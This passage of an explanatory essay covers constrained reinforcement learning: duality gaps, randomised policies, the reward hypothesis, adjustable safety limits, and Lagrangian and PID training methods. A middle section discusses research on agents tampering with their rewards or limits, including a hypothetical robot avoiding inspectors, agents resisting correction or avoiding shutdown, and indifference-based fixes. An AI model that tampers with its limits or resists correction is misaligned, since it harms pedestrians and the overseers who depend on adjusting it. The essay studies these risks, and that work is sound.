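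In a linear problem, the trade-off between reward and safety can have straight stretches, where a fixed penalty can give different policies the same score. In the two-state example, the best reward within the limit is 0.4. The penalised objective at λ = 1 also has a maximum of 0.4, so the duality gap is zero, consistent with the theorem. But always moving also reaches that maximum, with an expected safety score of −0.6. Similarly, for the delivery robot at λ = 0.5, the moderate style, the fast style and every mixture of the two score 70, although the fast style has twice the permitted cost.

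In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that every policy that solves the constrained problem is also optimal for the penalised reward at λ*, but a policy that is optimal for that reward may not solve the constrained problem. If the penalised reward has only one optimal policy, that policy is the constrained solution. If it has several, the designer still has to find one that meets the constraints.

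Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the example of a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at its base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can return to the base or stay. Choosing between the two options by a fair coin toss at each step meets the requirements, because the agent then spends exactly a third of its time in each place. To express the task as a single reward, the designer gives the base a value of 1 and chooses a weight for each region. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, all policies earn the same reward, including staying in one region forever. They avoid this problem by adding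 the multipliers to the state that the agent observes.

The amount of reward at stake varies between problems. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that a finite problem with n limits always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states, so with one limit the best policy mixes two non-random policies that differ in a single state. In a problem with millions of states, those two policies will often perform almost identically, so a designer who settles for the safer one loses little reward. The loss is large when a few decisions dominate, as in the two-state example. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties to be widespread and maintain that their patrol task is not contrived.

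The theorem is also weaker when a neural network represents the policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is then at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how far the network falls short of imitating an arbitrary policy. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies ε by 100. They tested this on a grid where an agent could reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one. When they forced the agent to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, larger groups produced larger gaps, and with very large groups the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

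They also concede that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A bell curve around one steering angle can't represent "go left three times out of four, otherwise go right", so the trade-off curve for such networks may still have hollows.

Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers agents that know only a range for the transition probabilities and must meet their limit in the worst case. It gives an example where the gap is above zero. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

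### Objections to randomised policies

The theorem's guarantees all depend on letting the agent act at random, which many designers won't accept. Szepesvári writes that randomisation is "just too hard to sell" in many applications. If a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable, whether anyone can reproduce the result, and how to explain it. He sees the same difficulty in autonomous driving. Engineers can make the behaviour reproducible by recording the random numbers, but this doesn't help with accountability or explanation. After an accident, it is a poor answer to say that the robot takes this risk a quarter of the time and this was one of those times, even if the average is within the limit.

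Ruling out randomness halves the reward in the two-state example, from 0.4 to 0.2, and Szepesvári shows that the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and worst policies. He also presents a proof that deciding whether any non-random policy complies is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method can do it quickly for all large problems.

The proof takes the puzzle of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once and turns it into a pair of limits on an agent's total discounted reward. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves the starting point and 0 otherwise. If the network has N points, a complete round trip earns exactly 1 + γ^N + γ^2N + …, and no other non-random policy earns that amount. One limit sets this amount as the minimum total, and the other sets it as the maximum. A non-random policy that meets both limits therefore solves the puzzle.

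In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) also consider random actions often unacceptable in safety-critical settings, and identify a large class of problems that don't need them. In these problems, states are continuous and no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next one. Physical systems with random disturbances usually satisfy this. Non-random policies can then achieve every combination of reward and cost that randomised ones can. The duality gap is again zero, provided that some non-random policy meets the limit with a margin.

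Randomness in the state replaces the coin flip. Suppose "left" is a stretch of pavement and the robot starts somewhere along it, with every position equally likely. If its rule is to move only from the last quarter, it moves a quarter of the time. Its behaviour is reproducible because it always does the same thing from the same spot, but the rule is no easier to justify than a coin flip if the last quarter is no safer than the rest. Ties also remain, and Rozada and colleagues warn that finding the right policy can be difficult even when λ* is known.

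### Is one reward enough?

The same examples have become evidence in a wider dispute over Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. Szepesvári concluded that the hypothesis looks limiting for problems with constraints on expected totals. He added that methods developed for a single reward remain useful inside procedures that keep readjusting the coefficients.

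In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception and learning. The two-state example doesn't contradict this, because an agent could develop all of these abilities while maximising a reward that leads it to break a safety limit. They also remark, in support of their hypothesis, that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. That is true, but in the two-state example no weighted combination singled out the policy that stays with probability 0.75.

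Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough*, their reply to Silver and colleagues, that weighted sums miss solutions in concave parts of the Pareto front. This assumes that the front has concave parts. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues rules them out for limits on expected totals if the agent may randomise freely, so the argument is strongest for agents that may not.

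Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priorities, which no single number can represent. Suppose a designer holds that no number of extra parcels makes up for any increase in expected collisions. Even with λ = 1,000, 11 extra parcels outweigh an extra 0.01 expected collisions. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that using a single reward to build artificial general intelligence would create unacceptable risks of unsafe behaviour, even if the attempt succeeded.

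Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what preferences have to be like for Sutton's hypothesis to be true. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. The reward may depend only on the most recent observation and action, and the discount factor may vary from step to step. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

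- *Completeness*: the designer can compare any two distributions, even if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
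- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step to the start of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

Limits on averages can violate independence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, plan A has an expected reward of 0.5 and a safety score of 0, while plan B has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. If safety must average at least 0, A is better, because B breaks the limit. Plan C has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 1. Tossing a fair coin between A and C gives a reward of 0.25 and a safety score of 0.5, while tossing it between B and C gives a reward of 0.5 and a safety score of 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, but the one containing B earns more, so the preference reverses.

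The theorem does not show whether the axiom or the limit is at fault. Anyone who limits an average accepts that enough safe outcomes elsewhere can make an unsafe plan permissible, just as starts on the right offset risky moves from the left. A designer who objects to this has a reason to prefer a limit on every run or every step. Strict priorities satisfy independence but violate continuity, because a mixture with any extra risk of collision cannot be as good as one without it.

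Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, in which a task is a ranking of *all* policies. A reward expresses the task only if it ranks every pair of policies correctly without changing the states, actions, dynamics or discount factor. They prove that if any single reward can do this for a task with several objectives, a weighted sum of the objectives can too. One of their tasks ranks policies by safety if they fall below a safety threshold and by reward if they reach it. No single reward expresses this ranking except in trivial cases, where the two objectives rank policies identically, every policy reaches the threshold, or no policy exceeds it.

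The four driving styles illustrate the result. With a limit of 25, the correct ranking is moderate, cautious, clumsy, fast, with clumsy above fast because it exceeds the limit by less. Ranking moderate above cautious requires λ to be below 1.33, but ranking clumsy above fast requires it to be above 2.5, so no single coefficient produces the correct ranking.

Skalse and Abate find that if a task only means that one particular policy should be optimal, a suitable reward always exists, as long as that policy is non-random and depends only on the current state. They reject this definition as too weak because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank the policies that training does find. At λ = 0.6, for example, the moderate style correctly scores highest of the four, with 68, but the fast style comes second with 65, ahead of the cautious style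 with 57. If training produces the fast style instead of the moderate one, the robot will have 50 unsafe steps per episode, twice the limit, even though a compliant style was available.

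## Arguments for explicit limits that can be changed after deployment

On some problems, a fixed penalty with the right coefficient produces the same policy as a limit. Some researchers still prefer an explicit limit because people outside the design team can check it, and some also want those people to be able to change it later. Several of their arguments support only one of these aims.

### Checking a limit and loosening it

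Ramirez and colleagues argue that explicit limits make developers more accountable. Others can check whether a system meets a stated limit, such as at most 25 unsafe steps per episode. To relax the requirement, a developer has to change the stated number, which others can notice, whereas lowering the coefficient of a fixed penalty looks like ordinary tuning. In their example, a classifier is supposed to have no fairness gap, but its developer accepts a small gap in return for accuracy and then reports only the accuracy.

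This is a good argument for writing the limit down, but a weaker one for any particular training method. A developer could train with a fixed penalty, promise the city at most 25 unsafe steps, and let an auditor reject the robot if it exceeds that limit. Ramirez and colleagues accept that people can still measure the level a penalty produces. They object that there is no stated level to compare it with, but the developer can supply one. Training against the limit also uses the promised number to guide the training itself.

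Checking an average can take a lot of data. The robot that spends one episode in forty jammed against a shop window has an average cost of 25. An auditor who watches 20 episodes has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no unsafe steps. With 100 episodes, the chance is still 8 per cent. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) say in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that such patterns are common. They explain that a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble, so a few runs have very high costs.

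An auditor who watched enough episodes would pass this robot, since a limit on the average permits rare disasters. That is a reason to limit a different measure, such as *conditional value at risk*, which Ray and colleagues mention. It is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 10 per cent of episodes, the robot at the shop window averages 250 unsafe steps, while the one that brushes against things in every episode averages 25. A limit of 50 on this measure would fail the first robot and pass the second, though someone has to choose the 10 per cent as well as the 50.

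### Requirements and preferences

Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits only for quantities that must stay above, below or within a meaningful threshold. They think penalties may suit soft preferences, and also stand-in measures with no clear threshold, where a limit can separate acceptable from unacceptable more sharply than the problem warrants.

Ray and colleagues compare agents by ranking every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. This rule gives a practical way to choose between a limit and a penalty. With a limit of 25 unsafe steps, a robot that delivers 95 parcels with 26 unsafe steps ranks below one that delivers 10 parcels with 25. If the city would accept that ranking, staying within the limit is a requirement. Few people would accept such a ranking for jerky braking, so a penalty is the better choice there.

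A limit can be non-negotiable for the robot and still be adjustable. The city decides how many collisions to allow and can change that number after deployment, but the robot may not exceed it to deliver more parcels.

### Keeping safety separate from the task

Ray and colleagues want designers to specify safety separately from the task. Safety engineers already work by keeping systems away from hazards. Learning algorithms also tend to need less data when they exploit a problem's structure, and Ray and colleagues think the division into "do"s and "don't"s is useful structure. They conjecture that separate cost functions make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. For example, a reward for assembling widgets may be little help in assembling doodads, but a cost for striking a human applies to both jobs.

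*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly claims that a system inferring rewards from an expert's behaviour must model safety explicitly if those rewards are to transfer efficiently to new tasks. For example, if an expert driver slows down near a school, a system that infers a single reward can't tell whether slowing down was specific to that trip or a precaution to take on every trip.

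*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) finds that constraints inferred from demonstrations approximate the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, not the set of failures. These are the states outside the viability kernel in Massiani and colleagues' theorem, and they depend on how the machine moves. A light robot heading for a canal can stop within one metre, while a heavy one may need three. A constraint learned from the light robot would therefore let the heavy one get too close to stop in time.

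Ray and colleagues had in mind a new task, not a new machine, so this doesn't refute them. Also, a hand-written cost of 1 for touching a pedestrian doesn't depend on braking distance. The 2025 paper suggests that learned constraints might transfer better if they used features that don't depend on the machine's dynamics.

Ray and colleagues' point about saturation also favours thresholds, because a threshold can mark where further reductions stop being useful. They note that objectives that only trade off several quantities have no standard equivalent. Saturation is a reason to make the threshold *adjustable* only if the saturation point moves. A following distance that is long enough on a dry road may be too short on ice, so the limit should change with the weather. Collisions with pedestrians don't saturate, so a limit of 25 is a compromise between safety and deliveries, and people may want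 to renegotiate it when either becomes more important.

### When the cost function is wrong

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward function to the cost function, since a designer can make mistakes in either. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and that separating the two may make this easier. They concede that the cost function can still be wrong.

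Experiments by Li and colleagues show how a limit can make errors in a learned cost function hard to notice. They trained simulated robots on cost functions learned from two kinds of labels, which recorded which of two runs was safer and whether each run was safe. A program generated the labels from the true costs. The standard preference model learns to rank runs but can be inaccurate about how much worse one is than another, and it underestimated the costs of the rare, very costly runs. On three navigation tasks, agents trained with this model ended close to the learned limit while breaking the true one.

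| Task | True limit | Actual cost with the standard model | Actual cost with Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

An auditor who relied on the learned cost would have approved agents that exceeded the true limit by 20 to 35 per cent. Li and colleagues' method raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs, and this brought the actual costs within the limits. Learned costs can also overestimate danger. A third method did this so badly that its agent earned 5.8 on the Goal task, compared with 23.5 for an agent trained on the true cost.

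A limit learned from labels is also harder to adjust. The boundary in the learned cost is always zero, and the "safe" and "unsafe" labels determine how much risk is acceptable. A city that wanted to halve the permitted risk would have no meaningful number to change. When Li and colleagues lowered the training limit for the standard model, the actual cost fell, but the balance of reward and safety was worse than with their own method.

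### Priorities that designers can't settle in advance

Vamplew and colleagues argue that because even philosophers who specialise in ethics disagree about it, the people who specify a system's rewards can't be expected to get them right, "especially not in one go". Priorities are also likely to change during a long deployment. The engineers who build a system are mostly not ethicists or lawyers, don't own the value it produces, and may not bear the final responsibility for using it. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that other people must decide how the system balances its objectives, and that these people need a clear explanation of the available trade-offs.

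The premises are plausible, but they support adjustable weights as much as adjustable limits. Vamplew and colleagues argue for keeping several rewards separate, which leaves open how to combine them. The argument for limits also needs the earlier point that a council can debate a limit on the number of unsafe steps more easily than a penalty coefficient.

Adjusting a limit also helps only with hazards that somebody has thought to measure. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh animal safety against production. If the factory has limits only on injuries to people and damage to products, tightening them won't protect the parrot. For such cases, Vamplew and colleagues want the system to defer to a responsible person or shut down safely, and to report what happened if it has no time for either.

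### Risk that varies with place

In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue for changing limits more often. The right balance between reward and safety differs between an empty highway and a crowded urban area, so they conclude that a self-driving car could travel more efficiently if it could adapt to different thresholds without retraining.

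A single limit on collisions could work for both roads in this example, because a car can drive faster on an empty highway without having more collisions. The example makes a better case for an adjustable limit if the limit is on a proxy for danger, such as speed, or if a collision does more harm on one road than on the other.

If designers know in advance that a self-driving car will need different limits on the highway and in town, they can give each place its own cost function and limit and train one policy to meet both limits. Separate limits would also stop the car from offsetting risky driving in town with extra caution on the highway. Limits that people can change after deployment are most useful for circumstances the designers did not foresee, such as a new law or a street festival.

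### One limit for six tasks

Ramirez and colleagues expect thresholds to transfer between tasks more naturally than penalty coefficients do. Li and colleagues' experiments qualify this. In their main tests, each of six simulated tasks had its own limit, chosen to match its difficulty. They then repeated the tests with a limit of 20 for every task. These are the returns of the agent trained on the true cost:

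| Task | Its own limit | Return | Return with a limit of 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | +7% |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | +1% |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | +6% |
| Goal (navigation) | 20 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 0% |
| Push (navigation) | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | −62% |
| Button (navigation) | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | −71% |

Li and colleagues write that tight limits make complex tasks infeasible. This agent did meet the limit on Push and Button, with average costs of 19.8 and 18.5, but it did so by doing much less of the task. On the three running tasks, the agents used up the larger allowance and committed about four times as many violations, but earned at most 7 per cent more return. A single limit was therefore too tight for Push and Button and looser than necessary for the three running tasks.

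A threshold can thus be in sensible units and still be a bad choice. To choose well, a designer needs to know roughly how much reward the agent would lose under each limit, the same information they lacked when choosing a penalty. But even a bad threshold sets the level of harm if training succeeds, while a bad guess about λ leaves it unknown.

Li and colleagues reasonably matched the limits to the difficulty of the tasks, because they wanted the tests to distinguish between methods. A regulator who did the same would allow the most harm where the work is hardest to do safely. That may sometimes be right, perhaps for an ambulance, but the value of the work would have to justify it.

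### Who may move the limit

Companies have a commercial reason to ask for looser limits. If the delivery company raises its robot's limit from 25 to 50 unsafe steps, the expected reward rises from 82.5 to 95 per episode. The company gets the extra reward, while pedestrians bear most of the risk from the 25 additional unsafe steps.

Ramirez and colleagues' point that loosening is visible holds only if outsiders can see the current setting. If a deployed robot obeys a new threshold immediately, an employee could loosen the limit in the busy weeks before Christmas and restore it before the next inspection. Having to retrain the robot makes this harder, because retraining takes time and usually involves several people. A designer who removes that obstacle should add another, such as recording every change in a log that the company can't edit.

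Vamplew and colleagues' argument about responsibility is a reason not to let engineers decide alone, but it leaves open who should decide. Benefiting from a system is a poor reason to let someone set a limit that protects other people. A passenger late for a flight has a stake in the car's speed but no right to accept extra risk on behalf of pedestrians. The passenger could reasonably choose how hard the car may brake, as long as this doesn't endanger anyone outside.

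### What a looser limit is worth to the agent

The agent may also be able to influence the limit. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define an *instrumental goal* as a means of obtaining reward. An agent has such a goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes.

Loosening a binding limit meets the second condition, and the Lagrange multiplier λ* measures how strongly. For the delivery robot, raising the limit from 25 to 50 is worth 12.5 parcels per episode, so a reward-maximising robot would give up any smaller number of parcels per episode to get the limit raised. It might, for example, avoid streets with inspectors so that its record looked good enough to justify a looser limit.

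The incentive is strongest at stricter limits, because λ* is higher there, and it disappears once the limit no longer restricts the robot. For limits on expected totals, the agent can gain at most λ* times the size of the change, because each further loosening of the same size adds no more reward than the one before it.

The first condition, that the agent can influence the limit, is often not met. The limit is usually constant during training, so no action affects it and training never rewards trying to change it. An incentive to influence it arises if people adjust the limit in response to the agent's behaviour while the agent is still learning, or if the agent plans using a model that includes people's reactions. Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents at the time were mostly incapable of serious tampering, but expected the problem to become more common as agents improved.

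They illustrate it with a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its initial reward mistakenly favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the reward, but the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reward maximiser sets the reward so that rocks and diamonds both count, and then collects both.

Everitt and colleagues compare two agent designs that judge future outcomes by the agent's current reward function. The first takes into account that a later change to its reward would change its behaviour, so it avoids the user, who would correct its mistaken reward, and gathers rocks. The second plans as if it would always pursue its current reward, so it has no reason to seek or avoid a change. It walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

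With an adjustable limit, the first design would resist tightening, because a tighter limit would mean fewer parcels, which is worse by its current standards. It would also resist loosening if it judged the future by its current limit, because its later behaviour would break that limit. The second design wouldn't resist either change, but it wouldn't prepare for one, so it might start down a long, crowded street just before the city tightened the rules.

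The second design's neutrality depends on the assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent. A public safety limit may violate this assumption. If pedestrians know that the limit is strict, they may step in front of the robot more often, which gives the robot a reason to prefer a looser limit. Publishing the limit makes it easier to audit but can weaken this neutrality.

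### Making the agent indifferent

Another approach cancels the agent's gain. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to concert-goers old enough to drink and later serves drinks to people wearing them. It maximises its total reward by giving everyone a wristband. Random human checks catch only a few of the errors, and the robot expects a reward of 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by apparent age.

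Their solution is a *corrective reward*, which the agent receives when its reward changes from R to R′:

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the agent could still have expected under the old reward, and V(R′) is what it expects under the new one. The correction offsets any loss or gain from the change, so the agent behaves beforehand as if no change were coming. Afterwards it pursues the new reward.

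The same idea can apply to a limit. If the city tightens the delivery robot's limit from 25 to 10, its best expected reward falls from 82.5 to about 66.7, and the correction adds 15.8. If the city loosens the limit to 50, the correction subtracts 12.5. The robot's total is 82.5 in every case, so it gains nothing by influencing the decision. These figures came from a table of four driving styles, but in practice someone has to estimate what the agent could have earned under each limit. Any error in the estimated difference between limits leaves the agent with an incentive of that size to influence the decision.

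Some ways of calculating the correction can give an agent bad incentives. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a simulated agent can gamble after building an arm that presses a button if the agent loses. Some versions of the correction give the agent what it expected before the gamble, so losing leaves it no worse off. One such agent always gambles, even at bad odds. A delivery robot with a similar correction could take a reckless shortcut and arrange for its limit to be tightened if the shortcut went wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that calculates the correction only once the agent has reached the state where people can shut it down, so the agent may still have an incentive to avoid that state.

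Even if the correction is calculated correctly, the agent has no reason to keep it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it, and they suggest leaving the agent a small share of the new reward to make the arrangement more stable. *Human Control* (2023) notes that an indifferent agent needn't have any incentive to preserve equipment it uses only when people shut it down, or to make sure it receives the correct instruction. A robot indifferent to its limit would likewise have no reason to repair the receiver through which the city sends new limits. A later version, *causal indifference*, gives agents an incentive to prepare for all the instructions they might receive.

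*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes offering every action in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that rejects them. Because the agent loses no reward by rejecting an update, it has no reason to sacrifice reward to prevent one. A small constant bonus for accepting then makes the agent prefer to accept updates, rather than being indifferent to them. However, a robot built this way would accept an improper loosening of its limits as readily as a proper one, unless a separate check verified the sender.

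Everitt and colleagues describe a different way to remove the influence, in which the agent pursues the reward that people *would* have chosen if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent's actual behaviour can't change that choice, but the agent may then ignore a real update that people wouldn't have made under the safe policy. If a city tightened its limit because the robots had been knocking people over, the robots could disregard the new limit, since they wouldn't have knocked anyone over under the safe policy.

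These methods address the agent's motives but don't settle who is authorised to make changes. Everitt and colleagues note that the choice between their first two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. If an agent accepts every change, the city can easily correct it, but anyone who has stolen the city's password can change it just as easily.

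### A fixed floor with room above it

One compromise is to fix a minimum standard of safety and let people choose stricter settings, as some providers of language models do with their rules. For the delivery robot, the city could set a maximum of 25 unsafe steps per episode that only the city can change, and the company could choose any limit up to 25.

Setting a maximum for the adjustable limit reduces what anyone can gain by influencing it. Suppose the company has chosen a limit of 10. With no maximum, loosening the limit to 50 would raise the expected reward by 28.3. With a maximum of 25, loosening it could raise the expected reward by at most 15.8. That incentive is still substantial, and raising the maximum itself to 50 would add a further 12.5.

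Li and colleagues' results suggest that the maximum limit should differ between tasks. A maximum of 20 for all six tasks would have made Push and Button hardly worth doing, while a maximum of 40 would have let the limit for the running robots rise to eight times its original value.

Letting anyone tighten a limit can be dangerous, even if only a regulator can loosen it. A mistaken tightening usually only reduces deliveries, but a robot that stops to avoid contact can block a fire exit, and a competitor with access to the setting could put a whole fleet out of service. If the cost function counts only collisions, neither harm would show up in the number that everyone is checking.

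## Training a policy to meet a stated threshold

Engineers usually use the *Lagrangian method* to train a robot to meet a threshold. Like a fixed penalty, this method subtracts λc from the reward, but it adjusts λ during training to bring the cost c to the threshold.

### Raising and lowering the coefficient

Training starts with some value of λ, often 0, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their costs to estimate J_c.
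2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).
3. Improve the policy on the penalised reward r − λc, using any standard algorithm.

The constant η, the *dual step size*, determines how quickly λ changes. λ rises while the robot collides more often than the limit allows and falls while it collides less often. λ can't fall below 0, because a negative λ would reward the robot for colliding.

For the delivery robot, suppose that d = 25, η = 0.008, and each round of training finds the best driving style for the current λ:

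| Round | λ | Best style | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 50 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | Fast | 50 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | Fast | 50 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | Moderate | 20 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.56 | Moderate | 20 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 0.52 | Moderate | 20 | −0.04 |
| 7 | 0.48 | Fast | 50 | +0.20 |
| 8 | 0.68 | Moderate | 20 | −0.04 |

λ then drifts down to 0.48 again by round 13, and the cycle repeats, with one fast round for every five moderate ones. The cost over a cycle averages exactly 25, and the proportions match the best random mixture of the two styles. But each round produces only one style or the other. An engineer who happened to stop after round 7 would deploy a robot with 50 unsafe steps per episode.

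ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the method to a simulated two-legged runner whose average motor torque must stay under a limit to protect the motors. With the penalty coefficient λ fixed at 10 or 100, the robot applied no torque and stood still. With λ fixed at 0 or 0.00001, it moved forward but tripped over its hectic steps. When training adjusted λ, the robot walked forward within the limit. Coefficients also transferred poorly between implementations of the same task. In the paper that introduced this version of the method, λ = 0.1 pushed the reward down to −0.4, while in the blog's reimplementation, λ = 1 still left a reward of about 1,500.

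### Why the cost overshoots

A neural network changes gradually, so the robot's behaviour lags behind λ. While the robot has too many collisions, λ keeps growing, and it peaks only when the number of collisions is back down to the limit. By then λ is too high, so the robot keeps becoming more cautious. λ then falls until the number of collisions has risen back to the limit. At that point λ is too low, so collisions exceed the limit again.

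*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes this pattern in terms of control engineering. The plain update is *integral control*, in which the control signal is a running total of past errors. The swings in λ and the cost are a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

They add a term that responds to the current error:

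λ = max(0, K_P (J_c − d) + K_I · I)

I is the running total of J_c − d, which also can't fall below 0, and K_P and K_I are constants. This is *proportional-integral (PI) control*. As the cost falls toward the limit, the first term shrinks immediately, so λ starts to decrease before the cost crosses the limit.

The effect is like adding friction to a spring. Stooke and colleagues treat training as continuous motion, with x for the policy's parameters, g for the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and ∇g for the direction in which g grows fastest. Under the plain update with step size α,

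x″ + A x′ + α g ∇g = 0

The last term pulls the cost back towards the limit, and A x′ acts as friction. With too little friction, the cost oscillates around the limit. Adding a proportional term of strength β changes A to A + β∇g∇gᵀ. The added matrix never reduces the friction, and it acts only on movement that changes the cost.

In tests on a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons, the plain update made the cost oscillate at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and PI control damped the oscillations. Increasing K_I alone also removed them, but it lowered the reward because noise in the cost estimates made λ swing between extremes. Adding a third term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising, prevented overshoot entirely in one of the environments tested.

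PI control still reacts only to costs that have already occurred. Proofs that the Lagrangian method converges usually assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect. This delay matters most when the agent suddenly learns a new skill. On the Ant-Circle task, Achiam and colleagues found that the plain update kept the four-legged robot roughly within its limit for about 350 rounds. Then the robot learned to run, and the cost rose too quickly for the multiplier to keep up. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could substantially reduce their reward.

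### Calculating the coefficient afresh at each update

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed, avoids the lag by calculating a new multiplier at every update. It estimates g, the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and b, the direction in which the cost rises fastest. It then looks for the change Δ in the policy's parameters that solves a small problem:

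maximise gᵀΔ, subject to (J_c − d) + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The first condition requires the predicted cost after the update to be within the limit. The second keeps the new policy inside a *trust region*, where its action probabilities are close enough to the old ones for the predictions to be reliable. H measures how much those probabilities change. Solving the problem also yields the multiplier, which the algorithm discards before the next update.

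If the step breaks the limit according to the sampled data, the algorithm shortens it. If no step in the trust region can bring the predicted cost within the limit, the algorithm reduces the cost as fast as it can, regardless of the reward.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an exact update is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which one step of the new policy changes the expected future cost. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below roughly 0.07.

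Most of the experiments in "Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) added a safety margin. A learned model predicted the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, and the algorithm counted that chance as extra cost. In the paper's tests, CPO held the cost close to the limit more steadily than the plain multiplier update did, without giving up reward.

### Charging for the excess

A penalty on only the cost above the limit d does not need a stored multiplier. Suppose training maximises J_r − β · max(0, J_c − d)². Each update then weights cost relative to reward by 2β(J_c − d) when the cost J_c is above d, and by zero when it is below. This is in effect the proportional term of a PI controller without the integral term.

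A penalty of β times the squared excess leaves the cost somewhat above the limit. Training settles where the penalty's coefficient on cost, 2β times the excess, equals the Lagrange multiplier λ*, so the remaining excess is λ*/(2β). For the delivery robot, λ* is 0.5. If the robot can mix styles freely, it ends up with 30 unsafe steps at β = 0.05 and 25.25 at β = 1, against a limit of 25. The integral part of a PI controller removes this excess, because λ keeps growing as long as any remains. A penalty proportional to the excess also removes it if the constant is large enough, but its coefficient jumps from zero to its full value as soon as the estimated cost crosses the limit. With noisy estimates, the penalty may switch on and off repeatedly.

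In return, the quadratic penalty can come with a stronger guarantee. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* points out that earlier guarantees for constrained exploration covered only averages over the training run, so slack in one round could cancel out a violation in another. The delivery robot's six-round cycle would meet the limit on average. Averaging the networks from different rounds doesn't solve this, because the averaged network may not behave like a mixture of them. The paper proves that, with a quadratic penalty, the final policy itself comes close to achieving the best possible objective and to meeting the limit. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It requires only that some policy meets the limit, even with no room to spare, so it can also cover a limit of zero.

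### Tuning a step size instead of a penalty

The Lagrangian method replaces the choice of λ with a choice of η, which helps only if η is easier to get right. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a small classifier that sorted 400 points into two classes. The average predicted probability of class 0 had to be at least 70 per cent, although only half the points belonged to it. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as the fixed coefficient λ and then as the dual step size η. The table shows the resulting average probability for five of these values.

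| Value | As a fixed coefficient | As a dual step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 59.6% |
| 0.00215 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
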